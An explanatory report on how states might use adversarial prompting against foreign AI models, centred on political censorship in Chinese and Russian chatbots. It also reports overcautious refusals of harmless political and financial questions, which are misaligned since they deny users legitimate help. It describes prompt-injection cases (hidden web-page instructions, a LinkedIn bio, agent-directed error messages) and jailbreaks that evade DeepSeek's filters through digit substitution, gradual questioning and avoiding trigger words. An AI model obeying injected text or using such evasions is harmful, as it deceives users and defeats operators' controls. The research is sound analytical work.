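# Adversarial prompting in information competition between states

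## What is adversarial prompting, and why would states use it?

Adversarial prompting is the practice of giving an AI model text designed to make it break the restrictions its developer or operator set. A prompt is any text given to the model, such as a question, an instruction or a pasted document. Hobbyists, criminals and security researchers all write adversarial prompts, usually for whichever chatbot is convenient. In competition between states, the model comes from one country and the person writing the prompt, or the institution behind that person, belongs to another.

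Leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, and in some countries more than half the population uses AI, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). With an audience this large, a government that dislikes what these systems say about a war or a border has an obvious reason to try to change their answers.

### One channel for instructions and data

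A deployed model is a system in public or commercial use, built around a large language model. The language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), then the next, until it has produced an answer. The company adds filters that check what goes in and what comes out, standing instructions that users never see, and often a search tool that fetches web pages. An attacker may face any of these layers, and a trick that beats a filter may not overcome the model's training.

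IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes a translation app whose developer has written an instruction to translate what follows from English into French. When a user types "Hello, how are you?", the app adds the greeting to the instruction and sends both to the model as a single line. Only the wording shows where the developer's text ends and the user's begins. If the user types a new instruction instead of a greeting, the model receives two instructions and may follow the wrong one. In IBM's example, it follows the user's instruction and prints a taunt instead of a translation.

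Commercial products are more sophisticated than this. Their makers label each piece of text as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and rank the labels by authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the ranking in several vendors' documents: the trainer's hard rules come first, then the platform's and the developer's instructions, then the user's message. Web pages, uploaded files and search results have no authority, so the model may use them as information but should never obey instructions in them.

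Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a passage's style can override its label inside a model. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to recognise which label a passage carried, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could not rely on style. They then fed in a conversation about gardening in which every word carried the user's label. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning at 85 per cent, and as user text at only 2 per cent. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

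Older software had a flaw that looks similar, called SQL injection. Attackers could type commands into a web form and the database behind it would run them, until engineers made databases keep commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix does not work for language models. A language model does not separate commands from data; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that it is "not solvable, only containable".

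The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded falling success rates for prompt injection during 2025, as developers got better at training models to resist attack. But Ye and colleagues note that human testers still succeed nearly every time against models that score almost perfectly on standard tests. They suspect that the models have learned to recognise familiar attacks but still cannot reliably tell who is speaking. If so, a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist a patient, well-funded opponent.

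### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was set to refuse. Imagine that a publisher runs a chatbot for a reading club and instructs it never to give away the ending of a novel. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot refuses to answer. She then asks it to write a letter in which the detective, now retired, tells his niece about the case, and the letter names the murderer. Her second request needed no technical skill, and it worked because it no longer looked like a question about the ending.

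In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that a model reads on someone's behalf, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a harmless case. A software developer, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a note to his LinkedIn profile instructing any AI that read it to address him as "My Lord" and write in the English of the year 900. At least one recruiter's software then sent him a job offer that began "My Lord Arthur" and continued in something like Old English.

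The important difference is whether the user is fooled. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also states, and the user knows what is going on. In the LinkedIn case, the user was the recruiter, who had asked for nothing odd and presumably had no idea. Hidden text makes it easy to keep the user unaware. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections with six concealed instructions in it. The software that extracts text from pages dropped two of them before they reached a model, but the other four arrived as ordinary page text. A human visitor saw a price of £52, while the model received the price and, a little further down, an instruction to say that the service was free.

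Such traps are rare on the open web, but no longer unheard of. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one in 100,000. They also cite a Google measurement that found malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

Specialists do not all use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" in the same way. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training and an injection as any text that overrides an application's or a user's instructions, so they would class the reading-club trick as a "direct" injection. In international cases, the dispute is usually about who did what to whom, so naming the attack by who supplied the text is more useful.

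### What a rival might want

A state could use adversarial prompting for at least four purposes. The most obvious is to make a foreign model produce content that its makers suppress, and the natural tool for this is a jailbreak. Political restrictions are everything in a deployed model that limits or steers its output and actions on politics. They can come from a censor's orders or from a company's wish to stay out of elections. If a government got a rival's chatbot to describe a massacre that the rival denies, it could publish the exchange, embarrass the company, and show the rival's citizens how to get the same answer.

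States can also use jailbreaks to produce propaganda. An influence operation, an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it, needs a steady supply of posts, comments and fake articles, often in languages its staff write badly. Foreign models can write these. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for a Helsinki centre that advises the EU and NATO on hybrid threats, found that networks linked to China and Russia had used both foreign and domestic AI tools since at least 2022. Their use of these tools does not by itself show that they had to break any restrictions.

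A state can plant content for AI models without conversing with them. It publishes material so that models will learn it in training or find it in a search, then repeat it to users who trust the chatbot more than they would trust the source. Hanhijärvi describes the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of more than 200 fake news sites that publishes thousands of articles a day, most of them unappealing to human readers. Chatbots and search engines are therefore the likelier audience, though Hanhijärvi concedes that this strategy is difficult to prove.

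A rival may also want to copy the model's abilities. In distillation, a developer sends one model a large number of questions and trains another model on the questions and answers, so that the second model acquires some of the first one's skills. What the first model says about politics doesn't matter for this purpose. Governments already argue over this kind of copying because they fear losing a technological lead.

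### Which cases count

Plenty of things resemble adversarial prompting between states without being it. Three questions sort them, and a case has to pass on all three:

1. Was a state acting, or directing whoever acted?
2. Was the model foreign to the attacker?
3. Was the text built to overcome a restriction?

Success is not required. A ministry whose attack fails has still attacked.

A dissident whose government forbids any mention of a certain protest might ask her country's most popular chatbot about it, be refused, and then get an answer by recasting the question as a scene from a play. She has overcome a restriction, but this is not competition between states, because no state directed her and the chatbot is her own country's. Her government may call her a foreign agent, but the accusation doesn't change this unless there is evidence that a foreign state directed her.

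An official in a ministry's press office might ask a foreign chatbot, in plain words, for forty cheerful comments about a new dam, to post under invented names. If the chatbot writes them, a state has misused a foreign model, perhaps in breach of the company's terms, but this isn't adversarial prompting because the official had no restriction to overcome. It would be if the chatbot had refused and the official had then disguised the request as a school exercise. Safety testers make the same distinction. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, uses unmodified hazardous requests as a baseline and reserves the term "attack prompt" for versions reworked with an adversarial technique.

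Now suppose that a ministry adds hidden text to its tourism website, telling any AI assistant that reads the page to describe the disputed islands as the country's own territory and leave out the neighbour's claim. Assistants built abroad fetch the page for travellers planning a holiday. This is the only one of the three cases that meets every condition. A state is acting on foreign models, and the hidden text can work only by getting past a restriction, the rule that a web page is information and never a command.

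The example would fail the test if the ministry dropped the hidden instruction and openly printed a false history of the islands. A chatbot that repeated it would pass on a falsehood, but nobody would have broken a restriction. A state can therefore plant content, order propaganda or copy a model without adversarial prompting in the strict sense, and the harm may be just as great.

Some incidents could be mistaken for state espionage when the known facts show only prompt injection by a company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) described error messages from the Chinese company's command-line tool that instructed users' AI agents to hand over the user's login name, the computer's internet address and the agents' own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such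 prompts. A developer who was a customer of the company exposed the messages on a Chinese forum, and The Hacker News reported no state role and no evidence that any agent had returned the data.

The state's role is usually the hardest thing to establish, and both Beijing and Moscow benefit from that. According to Hanhijärvi, China's party bodies, ministries and military steer a large network of companies, celebrities and influencers, and outsiders struggle to tell exactly who does what. Russia hands much of its foreign propaganda to contractors, who often duplicate or contradict one another. A leaked work order is good evidence of state direction, but a message's agreement with the official line is not, because people can share a government's opinions without working for it.

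### How China and Russia think about AI and information

Chinese strategy is based on what its theorists call discourse power, the ability to shape the international order to fit the country's interests and values. The military's "Three Warfares" concept dates from 2003 and covers public opinion, the outlook of foreign decision makers and the legal basis for Chinese action. It applies in peacetime as much as in war. Since at least 2018, Hanhijärvi writes, researchers in the People's Liberation Army have wanted to use AI to manipulate social media abroad by writing posts, reading users' moods in real time and maintaining the appearance of grassroots support. A newer idea, "algorithmic cognitive warfare", shifts the aim from flooding platforms with friendly content to influencing particular people, which requires a lot of data about them.

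The same researchers worry about Western "biases" in the AI tools they might use. An army that finds a foreign model useful but doesn't trust it could try to jailbreak it or build its own, and China has the industry to build one. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company close to the security services, describe a system that tracks individual users' opinions and generates tailored content for operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong.

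Russia's guiding concept, "information confrontation", treats conflict over information as continuous and ties it closely to the regime's survival. Abroad, Russia aims to regain dominance over the former Soviet sphere and to wear down confidence in Western institutions. Sanctions, scarce capital and dependence on imported chips hold back its domestic AI industry, so Russian operators experiment with what is on the open market, often amateurishly and in very large volumes. This may be enough for a strategy of confusion, since a government that wants foreigners to distrust everything has less use for a model that argues well.

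Hanhijärvi's evidence stops in September 2025 and relies on Western analysts and the AI companies' own reports. In that evidence, most of the AI-assisted operations from both countries reached few real people. As Hanhijärvi describes them, neither country's doctrine singles out jailbreaking foreign models as a goal, and AI appears mainly as a way to do familiar things faster and in more languages. Reach may be the wrong measure for Russia, though. Leaked documents show Russian disinformation workers counting Western press coverage as a "metric of success", and by that standard a clumsy attack on a chatbot could succeed just by making the news.

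## How are political limits built into a chatbot?

Political limits can be built into a chatbot in five ways. Developers can keep material out of the training data or train the model further on approved answers. The company that runs the chatbot can give it standing instructions, filter questions and answers, and choose which websites its search tool reads. If the developer releases open weights, which are model files that anyone can download, run and retrain, any limits trained into the model come with those files, but filters stay on the company's servers.

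| Where the limit sits | Who controls it | Comes with open weights? | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone who publishes or censors the text it collects | Yes | Planted content |
| Later training on approved answers | The developer, then anyone who retrains the files | Yes | Jailbreaks, retraining |
| Standing instructions | The operator of the service | No | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, changes by insiders |
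| Filters on questions and answers | The operator | No | Wording that the filter does not recognise |
| Search sources | The operator, the search engine and whoever publishes the pages | No | Planted content, prompt injection |

### Training data and approved answers

A jailbreak cannot recover an event that is missing from all of a model's training data, but developers can rarely remove a famous event that thoroughly. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) describes keeping all objectionable content out of training sets of the usual size as effectively impossible.

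Web censorship can leave gaps in a chatbot's answers that no developer planned. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which even Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. The models did not show this effect in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, probably because they had learned Simplified Chinese from censored web text.

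After this first stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers, often with people or other models scoring its attempts. They can teach it to refuse a question about a massacre in the same way they teach it to refuse a request for bomb instructions. Jailbreaks work against such refusals because the suppressed material is usually still in the model. Someone who has the model's files can get around the refusals without using prompts. *Refusal Steering* (2025) altered the internal activity of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and cut its political refusals from 92 to 24 per cent, while the model still refused nearly all harmful requests.

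### Instructions, filters and search

Standing instructions are the easiest layer to change, because the operator can edit some text and the chatbot behaves differently within minutes. But users can sometimes write prompts that make the model print the instructions or ignore them. Anyone who downloads the model's files and runs them can also replace the instructions with their own.

A filter is a program separate from the model, and it may remove an answer that the user has already begun to read. This happened in January 2025 in the Chinese company DeepSeek's app, which had just become the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) describes what happened when a user asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The app started to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then replaced the text with an apology and a suggestion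 to talk about something else.

The model had begun a real answer, so a system outside it must have screened the text and removed it. A model trained to refuse this question would have refused from the start. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an external "risk control system" in the company's official service, separate from the safety of the model itself.

Running the model outside DeepSeek's own service should show which limits are filters, because the filters are not part of the model. Meyer ran a small version on a laptop, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the repression of the Uyghurs. It did not answer whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump, so some restriction seems to come from training. The comparison is imperfect because the small versions are other companies' open models that DeepSeek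 trained to imitate its own. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* cites a user's report that a locally run DeepSeek model changed the subject and repeated official lines.

Ablove and colleagues located the filters more precisely by decrypting the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive queries in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and sent each of the 240 versions to every chatbot five times. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14, although the same regulator oversees all five companies.

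A filter that stopped a question nearly always stopped it in all five runs. The filters on answers were erratic. Counting each service separately, 349 queries had their answer removed at least once, but only 29 had it removed every time. A model words its answer differently on each run, and the filter reacts to the wording. The filter regularly removed DeepSeek's answer to "Who is the leader of China?" because the correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. By the time a filter removed an answer from DeepSeek or Qwen, the user's computer had typically received almost all of it.

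Some services also searched the web and then stopped before answering. DeepSeek gave an unblocked answer 22 per cent of the time when it had searched the web, against 88 per cent when it had not. Fetched pages may bring forbidden names into the conversation, though DeepSeek may also search more often when a question is already sensitive.

Such crude filters also block harmless material. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about company reports to Chinese models and found that refusals depended on both the model and the route used to reach it. Refusals were rare (18 in 23,736 attempts), and the main trigger was a Chinese leader's name in the report. Kimi's native route also blocked six questions about Nintendo, whose annual report contains nothing politically sensitive.

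### What Chinese rules require

The basic rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that endangers national security or that other laws forbid. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

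The standards body National Technical Committee 260 turned these broad duties into numerical tests. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) requires companies to write at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and to draw 300 of them at random. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those 300. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set, which contains questions it should answer on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't comply by having its chatbot refuse every political question. The chatbot also needs to give acceptable answers, which is one reason to expect reframing (answers told from the official viewpoint) alongside refusals.

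A full national standard followed, in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud were among the organisations that drafted it, together with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) has requirements for nearly every layer:

- Companies may not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and they must filter everything they do use.
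- At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. The list starts with incitement to subvert state power and includes harming the national image, but also covers sex discrimination and breaches of privacy.
- Companies must check what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend those who persist with forbidden input.
- They must watch for "injection attacks" and "adversarial attacks", so defending against adversarial prompting is part of compliance.
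- If the model runs on the user's own device, a security module with a keyword library has to run beside it and update itself whenever the device is online.

The 90 per cent figure applies to output before filtering. Chinese regulators evidently don't expect training alone to make a model comply, and one bad answer in ten is far too many for a public service under these laws, so companies also need filters. An appendix suggests that the keyword library have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

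The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. The device rule also has a gap, because a person who downloads open weights and runs them with ordinary software has no reason to install the security module.

A further set of rules, for human-like chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026 with its own content prohibitions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures*. Scientific American reported that the draft again required "core socialist values".

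### What audits of the answers found

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025, they asked DeepSeek's R1 model, in Chinese, to comment on each one, using the API that connects other software to the model. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the reasoning with the answer.

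Twelve topics (1.9 per cent) produced only an error message or a blank, with no reasoning, which the paper calls hard refusal. Another 72 topics (11.1 per cent) showed what it calls semantic divergence, where the reasoning used keywords from the question but the answer contained none of them. Questions about the legal system, politics and history were affected most. Neither type occurred in questions about technology or the environment, or in 20 comparison questions on subjects such as the Nobel Prize in Physics.

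In a second test, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers used words such as "transparency" and "oversight" less often than V3's, and used words common in the Communist Party's newspaper, such as "innovation", more often. This is weaker evidence because V3, given a page of reasoning and no question, may have just reviewed the reasoning. Many of the words "missing" from R1's answers ("comment", "objective", "suggestion", "improve") are typical of a review, and "innovation" is an ordinary word in any discussion of the economy. The keyword test is sounder, though it too would count a good answer that used different words as suppression.

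Noels and colleagues, at Ghent University, compared 14 models from several countries. They gave the models the same request, "Tell me about" followed by a name, for 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They define hard censorship as a refusal, an error message or a stock reply, and soft censorship as an answer that leaves out a crime or achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models mention.

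Only 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 replies were refusals, but they were unevenly spread. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about anyone else. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but left a lot out of its answers. The study concludes that companies mainly tailor censorship to their home audience, although many of the 14 models, including Wenxiaoyan, showed no such pattern in their refusals.

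The form of a refusal also suggests which layer produced it. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and identical replies to filters, and refusals in varying words to training. Error messages came only from DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, and identical replies came mostly from the two Russian models. Some of the varied refusals may result from a lack of information about minor politicians rather than from political limits.

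The figures for soft censorship are less reliable. The answers of a panel of mostly Western models determined what counted as an omission, so a non-Western model that assessed a politician's record differently would be counted as censoring it. For people born in China, the panel's answers agreed on a crime, or a stand against a crime, in only 9 of 57 cases.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) supports the home-audience pattern with a tighter comparison. It found that Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign country. It also found some evidence that Chinese models single out politics more than American models do, but this result was not statistically significant.

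### A feature inside the model

Audits like these show only what a chatbot says in response to the questions auditors think to ask. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for political differences in the internal activity of two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from the American company Meta. Researchers can break this activity down into features, which are recurring patterns that each go with some subject or behaviour. A crosscoder is a network that learns one list of features for two models. Standard crosscoders tend to find features the models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5 per cent of the list for features found only in Qwen and another 5 per cent for features found only in Llama.

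Researchers labelled one feature in Qwen's share "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. They then steered the model by strengthening or weakening this pattern while it wrote. The unaltered model refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. It produced something like propaganda when the feature was turned up, and a more truthful answer when it was turned down. Across 30 prompts, another AI model rated Qwen's answers as more aligned with the party's positions the further the feature was turned up, and the text stayed coherent. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. Narrower features covered Taiwan's sovereignty and the political status of Hong Kong.

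In this model, the refusal and the official account seem to depend partly on the same internal pattern, which anyone with the weights can adjust. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. That feature appeared in four of five training runs of the crosscoder, while the CCP feature appeared in all five.

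Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Alibaba may have trained the political answers deliberately, or the model may have learned them from large amounts of official text, and steering experiments can't show which happened. The researchers found a similar feature in a second Chinese model, from DeepSeek, but that model was built on Qwen3-8B, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. They also looked for ideological features because earlier work had led them to expect some. Most of the features on the reserved lists reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour.

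### Russian chatbots

Russian companies have had trouble finding safe answers for their chatbots to give. The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* reported that former president Dmitry Medvedev was angry that the chatbot of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, refused to answer questions about Ukraine. In May 2024 the head of the presidential human rights council made a similar complaint, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). He noted that ChatGPT at least gave both sides. Yandex's head of AI development hinted in reply that a "wrong" answer could lead to criminal prosecution, a greater risk than annoying officials with a refusal.

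Samokhodskyi, the founder of Policy Genome, later tested Yandex's assistant Alice and five other chatbots on seven well-documented stories about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Res Publica reported that Alice endorsed the Kremlin's version in six of its seven Russian answers, including a claim that the massacre of civilians at Bucha was staged. In English, it mostly refused to answer. DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers. The Western models did not endorse it, though some gave the Russian version undue weight by treating it as one side of a debate. The test was small, with seven questions per language, and the European Union paid for it, but two independent evaluators scored the answers.

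Alice behaved like DeepSeek's app when asked about Bucha. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, quotes Samokhodskyi's account that the English version first gave a factually correct reply, then overwrote it with a statement that it could not respond. The model had produced an accurate answer, which a filter then removed.

### American chatbots

No American law lists forbidden political topics for chatbots, but the companies set their own limits, often to stay out of trouble. In the 2024 election year, Google had Gemini turn away questions about elections and candidates, even harmless ones, and suggest a Google search instead. OpenAI had ChatGPT send Americans who asked how to vote to an official information site. Both are deflections, replies that withhold help without openly refusing. In the Ghent study, Gemini with its default safety filters refused more than any other Western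 model, most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1 both turned down political requests with negligible malicious intent.

Elon Musk's company xAI is the clearest American case of an owner and his staff intervening in a chatbot's politics. In February 2025, users found a standing instruction in its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them.

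That summer, Musk publicly complained that Grok repeated the views of the mainstream media and promised to fix it. xAI soon added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Most of this happened in the two layers that an operator can change in an afternoon. Outsiders noticed because Grok's system prompt and searches were unusually easy to see.

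The US government has also applied pressure through its purchasing. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them, and a company can meet part of this duty by disclosing the model's standing instructions. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid, so the government has taken a side in defining neutrality. The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules because it doesn't apply to what a public chatbot tells ordinary users. But a company may find it simpler to adjust its model for all users than to keep a separate version for federal agencies.

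## Who has tried to get around the censorship of Chinese chatbots?

Private users, academics and campaigners made most of the known attempts to get around the political restrictions in Chinese chatbots, and they usually published what they did. Governments have tested the same chatbots and published the results as warnings. Government-backed testers mostly used plain questions to test political censorship. When they used jailbreaks, they were trying to get dangerous material, such as help with malware.

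### Odd spelling and patient questioning

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Western users soon noticed that it would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and within days some had found a way round this. The Daily Dot (2025) reported that a Reddit user asked about "Tank Man", the unidentified man who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989, and told the chatbot to replace certain letters in its answer with digits. DeepSeek had previously said the subject was beyond its scope, but this time it answered. Another user got it to criticise the Cultural Revolution, the decade of upheaval that began in 1966, and to mention the millions of deaths.

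Hombert, a finance professor in Paris, used a similar substitution in *Making DeepSeek Speak About Tiananmen* (2025). DeepSeek gave him a few sentences about a mass protest for political reform, a military crackdown, and the deaths of "hundreds or possibly thousands of civilians". It also said that individual freedoms had shrunk under Xi Jinping. These answers were accurate but brief, with less detail than an uncensored encyclopedia.

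In both cases the question was in ordinary spelling and only the answer was disguised, so the users probably got past the filter on answers, which can't match a forbidden name when digits replace half its letters. The model's training may have mattered too, since a model that learned to refuse on normal text may not refuse when the format is unusual. Hombert then asked DeepSeek why it refused to discuss Tiananmen, and it replied that it did so to avoid censorship and legal trouble. He took this as a sign that the model understood the trick, but a model's explanation of its own refusals is generated like any other text and is poor evidence of how the company built them.

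A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator went further and got R1 to call Taiwan a country, in an answer that included a promise to "vaporize the propaganda". R1 doesn't normally write like that, so Pliny had presumably prompted it to be defiant. If so, the answer shows that a user could break the restriction, but it is no better evidence than the official line of what R1 would say if it were neither restricted nor prompted to be defiant.

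Other attempts did not disguise their questions. On 25 January 2025, a researcher with the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, questioned R1 in Korean and worked up gradually to the most sensitive subjects. An early question was whether Xi was an authoritarian dictator. R1 replied that he had authoritarian policies but that the Chinese people supported him and his leadership was necessary for stability. The conversation moved on to the crackdown in Hong Kong, the odds of a war over Taiwan (framed as a military assessment) and the Communist Party's failings. When it reached Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, R1 described re-education camps, forced labour and the separation of families, and used the word "racism".

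The researcher concluded that R1 had explicitly called Xi a dictator, but the transcript supports only a weaker claim. The researcher introduced the premise by asking R1, in the final question, to explain Xi's "dictatorial behavior", and R1 answered that his style was "often viewed" as dictatorial. The researcher also doesn't report asking about Xinjiang in a fresh conversation, which would have shown whether the slow build-up was needed. R1 had refused none of the opening questions, so the prompts overcame reframing rather than refusal.

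At about the same time, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked DeepSeek about the massacre at Bucha and got Chinese government talking points. The Internet Governance Project's researcher found the contrast puzzling, but it is less so given that the two tests used different questions and only one was a long conversation steered towards criticism.

These accounts don't include how often the attempts failed. Reddit users rarely post screenshots of failed attempts, and the two academics each describe a session that worked. The security company Promptfoo was more systematic. According to The Washington Times (2025), it put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek and judged it vulnerable to jailbreaking. The anecdotes show that the restrictions could be broken in January and February 2025, but measuring a failure rate requires a fixed list of requests and a record of every attempt.

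### Reporters Without Borders and the limits of rewording

Press-freedom campaigners were less successful. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of DeepSeek's V3 model, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The testers set each account's location to New York and its language to Simplified Chinese. At least some of the tests took place in July 2025, when the testers asked about a lead-poisoning scandal that was then at its height.

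None of the three chatbots gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, several scientists' names appeared, then the whole answer vanished as the chatbot began to write "Liu". They asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, and both times it gave nearly the same reply about China's independent judiciary without naming her.

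The organisation found that rewording questions about human rights or the political system made no difference, and that asking in English, French or Japanese produced almost the same results as asking in Chinese. DeepSeek refused most often, and its refusals were explicit. Qwen and Ernie wrote longer answers with more misleading content. Ernie, for instance, described investigations into the Xinjiang camps as rumours spread by hostile forces.

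This doesn't contradict the successes of January. Reporters Without Borders describes rewording and translation, but not disguised spelling or a gradual build-up over a long conversation, so its testers may never have tried the methods that had worked. The organisation gives examples instead of counts, and "almost identical" is its own judgement. It also has a stake here. Its press freedom index ranks China 178th of 180 countries, and Ernie called it a "Western political instrument" when asked about that ranking.

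### Strike advice for Chinese workers

Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* asked which chatbot would be of most use to a Chinese worker with a grievance. The testers gave DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini five scenarios:

- basic rights in an electronics factory in Guangdong
- the "996" schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) at technology companies in Hangzhou
- collective action at work
- the Jasic case of 2018, in which the authorities arrested workers who had tried to form an independent union
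- a protest by delivery drivers, coordinated through the messaging app WeChat

DeepSeek refused direct questions about strikes or independent unions, sometimes after starting to answer. The testers photographed these half-written answers before they vanished and used them to work out which words to avoid. They replaced forbidden terms with milder ones and praised the official trade union before asking how it might improve.

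After enough of this, DeepSeek produced detailed advice on organising. It suggested sounding out colleagues one at a time, agreeing on main and fallback demands, and preparing a joint response, such as all taking sick leave at once, in case the employer punished the workers' representatives. It also confirmed that the 996 schedule was illegal and, without being asked, supplied the addresses and phone numbers of local labour offices.

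The Western chatbots discussed strikes freely but were less helpful. ChatGPT produced templates for petitions and complaints. It also recommended that workers contact two labour-rights organisations, but one had shut down years earlier and the other operated from abroad. Gazzetta warned that trying to reach such groups could attract the authorities' attention. Gemini analysed the Jasic case well, explaining that the state had objected less to the workers' demands than to their organising with outside support. But its practical advice was repeatedly to hire a lawyer, which many workers can't afford.

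DeepSeek therefore gave the most practical advice in this test, but Gazzetta rejects the conclusion that it is the better chatbot. Getting the advice took time and skill, the same question could produce different results on different attempts, and the testers could not get some information however they phrased the request. The comparison was also uneven, because the testers worked hard to improve DeepSeek's answers and describe no similar effort with the other two. A ChatGPT user who explained which organisations were safe to contact might have got better answers too. With five scenarios and no scoring system, the test shows that DeepSeek had useful knowledge behind its restrictions, but it is weak evidence of how the three chatbots rank.

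### Governments that published their tests

The United States has released the most figures. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 30 September 2025. The political part used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

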